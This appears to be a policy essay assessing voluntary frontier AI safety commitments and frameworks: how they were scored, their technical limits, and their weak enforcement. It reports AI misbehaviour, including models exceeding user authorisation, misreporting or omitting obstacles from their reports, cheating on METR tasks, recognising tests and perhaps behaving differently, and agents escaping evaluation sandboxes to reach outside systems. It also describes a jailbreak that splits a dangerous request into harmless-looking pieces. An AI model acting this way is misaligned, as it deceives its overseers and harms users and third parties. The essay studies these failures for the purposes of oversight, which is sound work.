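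Some of the published frameworks also omit elements that the companies had promised to include. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six contain all three elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These elements were the core of the Seoul commitments, and fewer than a third of the signatories had put all three in writing.

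Seven of the twelve companies wrote that they would try to bring out a model's full capabilities when testing it. All twelve included mitigations for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updating the framework, which are easier to promise because none of them commits a company to stop.

Cohere's framework differs greatly from the others, concentrating on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discrimination. Cohere argued that it should not have to cover models copying themselves or acting autonomously, because research on these risks was immature and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen. This is a reasonable point about the evidence, and at least Cohere explained its choice, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that most companies did not explain why they had left risks out.

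### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, examined how much the twelve frameworks committed companies to do. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether a company states the most harm it would accept from each type of risk, such as a number of deaths for a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage for a cyberattack. They scored each company on each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, where 10% meant it barely mentioned the subject and 50% meant its approach was moderately developed. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

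The median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above the others, followed by G42 (24%), and Cohere scored lowest (8%). Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for slight caution about G42's score. Anthropic's score applies only to the earlier version of its policy, because it published a new one in February 2026, after the assessment had ended.

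Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring practice on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 75% and 10% on two criteria and another scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 42.5% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would average 62.5%. For the twelve real frameworks, this combined score was 51%, almost three times the median score.

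| Part of the framework | Median | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Mitigations and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 28% |

These figures are the best available measure of the adoption gap for safety frameworks. A typical company could raise its governance score from 20% to 75% by copying what other companies do. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no new science, but only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

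Even a company that copied every competitor's best practice would score only 28% on measuring risk. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The low combined score suggests a knowledge gap but doesn't prove one. Companies may know how to state an acceptable number of deaths but prefer not to because the figure would bring bad press.

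The companies also did little to look for unexpected risks. None scored more than 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger that nobody had listed before. Most monitored a few known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their plans for a model that escapes human control mostly described research they hoped to do instead of measures they could already take, and the companies openly acknowledged this knowledge gap.

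Some companies weakened their promises when they revised their frameworks, often without a clear reason. xAI set specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

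### What a framework's score leaves out

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a cautious company with a short one. They also mention xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a *model card*, a published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

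They also checked whether a company described a process, without judging whether it was good. A company might therefore get a high mark for a clear threshold set so high that a dangerous model would never reach it, or credit for hiring an outside auditor who knows too little to find anything wrong.

The choice of evidence can also change how the companies rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta was more explicit about how its models might cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about companies' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, because a company can write a better framework than its rival while doing less safety work overall.

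Scoring written promises helps by giving companies at least a small reason to be definite, because Stelling and colleagues gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". But the public attention could also tempt a company to promise more than it intends to do.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Using evidence up to December 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Google six of seven marks for public reporting, including the one for publishing its safety evaluations. But in late March 2025, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

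Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had gone back on promises made at the White House and at an international summit. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough for the White House commitments to apply. Google had called the model its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would have been hard to argue that the model was behind the frontier. Google published a safety report about a month after the release.

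In an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on 29 August, a cross-party group of 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of violating its commitments. The activist group PauseAI organised and published the letter. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the charge, and TIME quoted the letter's warning that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". The signatories, including former Defence Secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, wanted Google to clarify its commitment. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians and four civil society organisations.

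Browne said that if companies like Google treated such commitments "as optional", they might race to release ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards. Kidron said that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and wanted to know when the testing had happened and who had done it. When the tests happened matters more than when the report came out, because a company that releases a model before testing it properly exposes the public to a risk it has not measured. If the tests were finished before the release, a late report is an inconvenience. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened if no report comes out with the model.

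Google could argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments. The White House text requires a report on each significant new model but sets no deadline. In Seoul, the companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their commitments, also without a deadline for each model. Read literally, a report published a month late still counts. But such a report is meant to let users and researchers judge a model when they start using it, and in March Google did not publish one in time for that. The parliamentarians therefore had a good case that Google had broken the spirit of its promise, though their case was weaker on the exact wording.

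A yes-or-no score would not capture the dispute, because it would not show that Google's safety report was late. Researchers scoring Google on the day it released its newest model would have found no report. Two months later, they would have found one and could have given Google the mark.

### A company with full marks and an unsafe model

Even a perfect and up-to-date score would not show that a model is safe. In an invented example, a company gets all 30 of Wang and colleagues' marks. Before releasing its next model, the company has its staff and a group of outside biologists try 300 times to get the model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Every attempt fails. The company also tests the other risk areas, publishes the results, guards the weights and offers a reward to anyone who finds a flaw.

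Two months after the release, a user divides the forbidden request into 20 harmless-looking questions, asks each one in a separate conversation, and combines the answers into a working method. The company had done everything on the list and deserved all 30 marks, but the model was already unsafe when it was released because the biologists had not thought of dividing up the request.

Suppose the company had known about the danger because 40 of the 300 attempts had succeeded. The White House list does not specify how a company must respond to such a result, so the company could publish the number, release the model anyway and keep its full score. Stelling and colleagues would be more likely to notice the problem, because they asked whether a company had thresholds and what it would do if it reached them. But if the company had set its threshold at 100 successful attempts, its own framework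 would still allow the release.

A small company whose model knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen might have no bug bounty, publish hardly anything and score 5 out of 30. Its model would still be much less dangerous than the other company's, because the danger depends mostly on what a model can do and whether the safeguards work. The score measures how many expected practices a company can show in public.

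The scores still have some use, because the practices they count probably reduce risk somewhat. OpenAI's red-teamers, for example, found problems in GPT-4, and the company fixed some of them. A company that does no red-teaming will probably miss dangers that a good red team would find. But none of the three groups compared its scores with actual harms. That would have been hard to do, because serious accidents are rare, companies do not report all their near-misses, and the companies with the highest scores also tend to build the most capable models.

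### Whether the promises changed anything

Even when a company follows a useful practice, it might have done so without making a promise. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 almost a year before it signed the White House commitments. Meta told the UK government that the commitments reflected things it had been doing for years. A high red-teaming score for either company is therefore weak evidence that the White House influenced it.

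The safety frameworks provide better evidence that the commitments had an effect. METR's first report, published in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, covered three policies. By December 2025 its list had twelve. The companies had agreed in Seoul to produce a safety framework by a specific date, and many of those that did so had never published one before. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not published frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues.

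This is not conclusive, because a company that already wants to publish a framework is more likely to sign a promise to do so, and lawmakers in the European Union and California were also starting to ask for such documents. Still, the Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have published later or not at all. The White House commitments contained no comparable task with a deadline, so any effect they had is much harder to identify.

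To get better evidence, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report, six months after making a promise, on what it has done about each part and what it changed because of the promise. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about them, and they recommend that other companies copy it. Such a report would still be the company's own account, and the company would be tempted to credit the promise with things it had planned anyway. But outsiders could compare the company's claims with what it was doing before it signed.

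## Technical problems that the lists could not settle

A company could follow every item on the three government lists and still not know whether its model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations, concludes that evaluations help to explore what a model can do but can't establish that the products built on it are safe in real conditions.

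### Soares's response to the UK request

Nate Soares of MIRI made the fullest early statement of this objection on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. He went through the UK government's nine areas and argued that a company's conduct and its consequences mattered, and that written answers about security policies or the expertise of red teams did not. Matthew Gray, who read the companies' answers more closely for him, noted that one company offered at most $15,000 for a reported flaw and another at most $20,000, and asked whether the difference mattered. The Cambridge reviewers had graded the companies from B to F against the government's list. Soares would have given all of them an F, but he was judging whether the policies were any good.

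His deeper complaint was about the government's wish that companies "identify and address" emerging risks. To Soares, this suggested a company that watches its models for risky behaviour and fixes each problem before moving on. He thought the whole current approach to building AI would probably become unsafe as systems grew smarter than people, and that companies would then find problems they could not fix. He asked what the plan was if tests began to show danger and the leading companies said they could not safely continue, with small research groups not far behind them. The UK survey advised each company to prepare for a pause, but it had no plan for what should happen when a less careful developer caught up. Many experts reject Soares's pessimism about current methods, but his question is a good one even if there is only a chance that he is right.

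Soares also wrote that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the survey that the UK Government had published four days earlier. The survey includes risk assessments, independent audits, and outside evaluators with expertise in a wide range of subjects, under contracts that limit conflicts of interest. Soares was commenting on the one-sentence summaries of the nine areas, and most of these measures appear in the detail below them.

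Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes on everyone else, leaving aside the value of what it builds. The estimate would help decide whether the company should be allowed to continue. In the UK survey, the company assesses the risk, and it may weigh the model's potential benefits in the same assessment. Outsiders supply some of the evidence or check that the company followed its procedure. An evaluator might find that a model can break into 14 of 50 simulated networks, and an auditor might confirm that the company tightened its security as promised. Neither would estimate how likely the company is to cause a disaster in the next year, which is the figure Soares wanted. He was wrong that the government had left out independent scrutiny, but right that it had not asked for an independent estimate of the overall risk.

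Such a panel would have faced the same knowledge gap. Actuaries can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but there are no comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. The panel's figures would have been largely guesswork, though the people guessing would have had no product to sell. Outside assessment has grown since then but remains limited. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The paper recommends auditing whole companies, including how they use their models internally and how they make decisions about safety, which is closer to what Soares had asked for.

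### What governments had been told by May 2024

Governments knew about the uncertainty but recorded most of it outside the lists. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the roundtable discussions at Bletchley on 1 November. Participants at the roundtable on misuse agreed that they were only at the early stages of understanding how frontier models work, and therefore of knowing how to develop adequate safeguards. Participants at another, led by the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said that the company selling a model should bear the burden of proving it safe, while scientists should design the tests. This only works if scientists can design tests good enough to prove that a model is safe.

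The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. According to the foreword to the full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the interim version was presented at the Seoul summit, where the companies affirmed that they would follow "current best practices".

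The experts' main finding on those practices was that no known method gives strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI. They described existing tests as spot checks that often miss hazards, partly because a system may behave differently with other users or after small changes. They wrote that developers understand little about how their own models work, and that companies often do not give outside auditors enough access. People could usually get round a model's safeguards with low to moderate effort.

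Michelle Donelan and the South Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho each wrote a foreword to the interim report. Donelan welcomed the attention it drew to "significant gaps in our current knowledge". Their two governments announced the Seoul commitments in the same month, so the commitments alone do not show that either government thought safety was a solved problem. The report has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government, so the forewords do not prove that the two governments accepted every finding. The experts also left policy out of their remit, so they did not say which of the companies' promises would be hard to keep with existing methods. The drafters of the commitments did not say this either.

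Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) did connect the science with policy in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They released the paper as a preprint in autumn 2023, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the companies signed in Seoul. They argued that larger models and more computing power would not solve the main safety problems, and that some might need breakthroughs that could come too late. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

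Bengio and colleagues wanted research and governance together because each is weak without the other. Regulators cannot require a reliable test that nobody has invented. And without outside constraints, a company that does not know how to make its model safe must either release a system that may be unsafe or fall behind a rival that is willing to release one. The paper therefore called for institutions that can act quickly, stricter requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and a burden of proof on developers. The companies in Seoul promised something close to the paper's "if-then" commitments, in which a company says in advance what it will do if it finds a particular dangerous capability.

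### Whether a test shows what a model can and will do

Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations are useful only if a model's behaviour in a test reliably predicts its behaviour afterwards. In 2023 researchers worried that a model might one day recognise a test and act differently. By 2026 they were measuring how well models could recognise tests, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*.

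Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, a study with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of chats and of longer tasks such as coding sessions. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Its score for the record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test:

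score = answers pointing to a test ÷ questions asked

A record that drew four such answers out of five would score 0.8. The researchers judged each model by how often it would give a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed would do this 50% of the time. The 12 models in the study did so between 76% and 89% of the time, and the best was Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

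The exact figures depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another, so they chose a separate set for each. They also found that every model rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, which could distort comparisons that mixed conversations from several companies' models. More importantly, they measured whether a model could spot a test when asked to. A model with this ability might never consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave the same way regardless. Some models do raise the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

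It is less clear whether suspecting a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot, and found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it showed signs of suspecting a test and 39% of those in which it showed none. It may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but the danger of the task could also explain both the suspicion and the safer behaviour, because a blatantly dangerous instruction looks more like a test and is easier to recognise as something to refuse. In another episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to go ahead, and did so.

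The lack of a consistent pattern makes test results harder to correct. If suspicion always halved the rate of unsafe behaviour, a company could double the rate it measured. But a model that suspects a test might behave better in order to pass, behave worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences, or hide an ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

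Measuring ability has also become harder. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided roughly the access that the UK government had recommended: the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. But the model sometimes cheated by exploiting faults in the test or finding the expected answer instead of solving the task. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

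| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A company with a threshold of 50 hours could have reported the model as well below or well above it. A list can ask for better access for outsiders, but such access did not settle the question here.

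METR also explained why seeing less misbehavior might have been more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not distinguish between these possibilities, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

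### How to show that mitigations are enough

In Seoul, companies promised to continue with a dangerous model only if their mitigations would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. To keep this promise properly, a company has to measure the remaining risk, and counting failed attacks is a poor way to do that.

Suppose 1 in 100 attempts to get round a model's safeguards would succeed. A red team that makes 300 independent attempts still has about a 5% chance of seeing them all fail. If members of the public then make 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 will succeed. The company would almost certainly find the weakness by paying for 30,000 test attempts instead of 300. This calculation assumes that the red team attacks the model in the same ways as the public. If criminals later invent a new kind of attack, 30,000 failed attempts of the old kind are little evidence that the safeguards will stop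 it, and nobody knows how to sample from attacks that don't yet exist.

Using several layers of defence helps, but by an uncertain amount. In another invented example, a model wrongly answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. Only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests gets through if the two fail independently, but 1 in 100 still does if the same trick defeats both. A company that multiplies the two rates without checking that the failures are independent could believe its product is 100 times safer than it is.

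Companies nevertheless have to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient, and they do so with some confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing a model this capable depends heavily on its safeguards, so misjudging them would have serious consequences.

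Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models from November 2026 had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI then changed which risky requests the models refuse, which thezvi thinks partly fixed the problem. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and disclosing this, but the episode shows that evidence about one model's safeguards cannot be assumed to apply to its successor.

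Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. The developer lists the hazards, explains how it deals with each, and makes specific claims that evidence could prove wrong. For example, it might claim that no novice could use its model to make a certain pathogen, and support this with a study of novices who tried. A reviewer could then ask whether the novices had enough time, or whether they had tried to get round the model's filter. A safety case improves on a list of completed tests because gaps in the argument are easier to see. But it needs evidence just as a test report does, and where nobody has a good measurement, the developer can only guess, however well organised the argument is.

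Some methods from older industries fit frontier AI poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing risk standards for AI mostly address systems built for a narrow purpose. One of the first steps in those standards is to define how people will use the system. The developer of a program that reads X-rays can do this in a paragraph, but a general-purpose model has uses its developer has never thought of.

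In 2023 the UK Government suggested that a company might accept a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that is common elsewhere. This works well when the practicable measures are effective, but if they are poor, a company can take all of them, meet the standard and still leave the public in considerable danger. The government paired the rule with risk thresholds, which would help only if companies could tell whether a model was below them.

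### Keeping a model within its instructions

The lists contain little on alignment, yet a company that trains a model to refuse certain uses is relying on that training to work. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons why it may not. The reward signal used in training rarely captures everything that developers want, so a model can learn to satisfy the signal instead of doing what they intended. The training data also cannot cover every situation, and a model may pursue the wrong goal in a new one.

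In November 2023, loss of control seemed to be mainly a problem for the future. According to the UK government's summary, the Bletchley roundtable on the subject said that current systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. By 2026, companies were selling *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and none of those three reasons still held.

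OpenAI planned to release an improved agent, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

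The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported Jain's view that this persistence is hard to balance against staying within permitted limits.

In a hypothetical example of this conflict, a user asks an agent to update a company's sales figures, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent leaves out the file and says it has finished. A well-behaved one stops and asks. A persistent one may look for another route to the same data, perhaps through an outside service the user never approved. If training rewards finished spreadsheets and the graders do not check where the figures came from, it will favour the persistent agent over the well-behaved one. OpenAI could penalise unauthorised routes in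 training, but it would have to recognise them, and too strong a penalty might make the agent give up too easily.

Known practices partly worked in this episode. OpenAI tested the model, found a serious fault and withheld the model, which is what the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage. But testing did not show OpenAI how to build a model without the fault, and the company still had to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends.

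OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. OpenAI evidently judged that it had made enough progress in seven weeks, but this incomplete reporting is still a milder form of one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market.

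### Agents that reached real systems

Several agents also reached other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. According to Digital Trends, they compromised external accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rai reported that another experimental OpenAI model had accessed a database belonging to an Australian health system. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which test versions of its models reached other organisations' platforms.

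A smaller incident on 20 September is easier to analyse because OpenAI published a timeline, which Mint summarised. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. An automated alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then halted similar work on its most capable models and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg.

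Existing methods could have prevented much of this. Isolating a computer from the internet is a well-understood security measure, and checking a network for gaps before a test does not require a theory of alignment. OpenAI's remedy was to cut off access, which it could have done before 20 September. A procedure for stopping a run as soon as an alert arrives would also have shortened the incident. These failures belong to the adoption gap, even though they happened at one of the companies with the most experience of safety testing.

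The lists also gave little guidance on containing a model during a test. The security items in the White House and Seoul texts aim to keep thieves and disloyal staff away from a model's weights, and neither text has an item on containment. However, two roundtables at Bletchley had called for developers to test new models in secure conditions.

Better isolation would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do. An agent that leaves its test environment to finish an assignment has the same basic fault as GPT-6.1 Astra, which went beyond its authorisation to finish a user's task. A sealed network can make up for this fault in a laboratory, but not for customers, who buy an agent largely because it can use their email, files and online accounts. Once an agent has that access, safety depends much more on whether it respects the limits it has been given.

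Isolation also makes tests less realistic, because a simulated internet is never quite like the real one. The less realistic a test is, the easier it should be for a model to recognise it as a test. A company that isolates its tests properly, as it should, may therefore learn somewhat less about how the model will behave outside the test. Monitoring can catch some of what isolation and testing miss, but nobody can yet be confident that it will keep doing so as models improve.

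### Whether practice and research advance together

The best defense of the lists is that none could have solved these problems in 2023 or 2024, and that following one helps researchers solve them. All three lists also included requests for research, so they went beyond what companies already knew how to do.

There is good evidence that practice has led to research. METR learned how badly cheating could distort its measurements by testing a real frontier model. OpenAI discovered the conflict between persistence and obedience in GPT-6.1 by running its usual tests. Alignment testing has also become much more specific. In 2023 the UK government's one example of a controllability test was whether a model could copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings, misleads users about its code and behaves well in realistic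 workplaces, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside group. Ziosi and colleagues note that many open problems are visible only because people have made substantial progress. They add that an area with few known problems may be one that nobody has examined closely.

Ziosi and colleagues also sort open problems by cause, which helps to show where a list is most useful. A list directly addresses problems that exist because companies have not properly applied methods that experts agree on, such as the gap in OpenAI's network. Other problems exist because scientists do not agree on an answer, such as how to test a model that recognises tests, and governments can only use a list to request research on these. In a further group, new AI practices conflict with established risk management. A company setting its own level of acceptable danger is arguably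 an example, and a government could correct that without waiting for a scientific discovery.

The reply is less convincing about speed, because safety research can advance and still fall behind the models. Some safety methods also become less useful as models improve. Li and colleagues found that newer models are generally better at recognising tests, so a test that worked well in 2024 may be less informative about a model in 2026. None of the three lists specified how much safety research a company should do, so a company could meet all of them while spending almost everything on making its models more capable.

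More basically, Soares doubted that companies or regulators would be able to tell whether alignment research was making progress, so he left it off his list of priorities for governments. GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates his concern fairly well. In its system card, OpenAI reported that the model matched its predecessor on most alignment tests but, as thezvi notes, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The equal scores could mean that the two models are about equally well aligned, or that the newer one is less well aligned but better at recognising a test.

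## Enforcement and incentives that the lists lacked, and what later laws added

Companies also fail to do things they already know how to do, such as isolating a training run properly. The government lists gave them little reason to do better. Nobody checked whether a company kept its promises, and breaking one carried no penalty. Companies set their own risk thresholds, and the governments had no plan for what to do if a company ignored the list and got ahead of its rivals.

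### A company that checks itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own scaling policy in the policy's first year. According to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company found a few small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to give the safety margin the policy promised.

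Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It was probably right, but outsiders could not check that judgement. It deserves credit for publishing the failures, which outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. Anthropic then changed the rule it had broken, extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, because it thought rushed tests were worse. That reason is sensible, but a company that missed a regulator's deadline could not extend it on its own.

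On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept it before changing the standard.

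### Two companies and one delay

A company may want to be careful but find that doing so would hurt its business too much. The companies and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a powerful model. Each can release it now, or spend three months and $10 million on safety work first. The customers are worth $200 million in profit. If the companies release at the same time, they get $100 million each. If one releases first, it gets $140 million and the other gets $60 million.

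Each model released without the safety work adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident. An accident would cost each of the two companies $200 million, whichever of them caused it, because customers and governments would turn against both. Each rushed model therefore costs each company an expected $30 million.

If both delay, each earns 100 − 10 = $90 million. If both release now, each earns 100 − 60 = $40 million. If only Alder delays, it earns 60 − 10 − 30 = $20 million, while Birch earns 140 − 30 = $110 million.

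| Profit in $ million (invented) | Birch delays | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Alder delays | Alder 90, Birch 90 | Alder 20, Birch 110 |
| Alder releases now | Alder 110, Birch 20 | Alder 40, Birch 40 |

Both companies would rather wait and earn 90 each than release now and earn 40 each. But if Birch waits, Alder earns 110 by releasing now and 90 by waiting. If Birch releases now, Alder earns 40 by releasing now and 20 by waiting. Releasing now is better for Alder in both cases. Birch is in the same position, so both release now and earn 40 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does even worse than the companies, because an accident would harm people outside the two companies, and the table leaves out that harm.

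Suppose both chief executives now go to the White House and promise to delay. The profits have not changed, so each company still gains $20 million by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Each will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than that. The embarrassment might cost enough for a company whose customers and staff chose it for its safety record, but probably not for a company without such a reputation.

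The size of the fine needed depends heavily on monitoring. If the fine were certain, $30 million would be enough. Alder would then earn $80 million by releasing early and $90 million by waiting, or $10 million and $20 million if Birch had released early. But if inspectors caught only half of all violations, breaking the rule would cost an average of $15 million, and both companies would rush again. The fine would then have to exceed $40 million to deter them.

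The effect of a fine also depends on who decides when a delay is necessary. If Alder sets its own threshold for waiting, it can choose one that its model never reaches, release now and earn 110 without incurring a fine.

A conditional promise, to delay for as long as the other company does, works better. If Birch would notice Alder's release within days and immediately release too, Alder would gain almost nothing from going first. Birch can see a release, but it cannot see whether Alder did the safety work or is secretly training its next model unless someone with access to Alder's records tells it. A third company in another country, which has made no promise and is not inspected, could also take customers from both.

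The example assumes that being first is very valuable. If the first company got $105 million and the second $95 million, Alder would earn $55 million by delaying alone and $40 million by rushing along with Birch, so it would delay without any law. In this example, the dilemma appears only when a head start shifts more than $20 million from one company to the other. People who argue that frontier companies can afford to be careful are often disputing the size of this shift, which nobody has measured well.

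### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best real example, because the company made an unusually strong promise and later explained in detail why it withdrew it. Anthropic had pledged to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, and in its 2023 answer to the UK government it called this pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

In the first version of the policy that September, Anthropic (2023) set out a procedure for keeping the promise. The company would test a model each time its effective computing power, which also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 would pass, but the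 next test would come by 396, well short of 600. If the safety measures were not ready by then, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, because such reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

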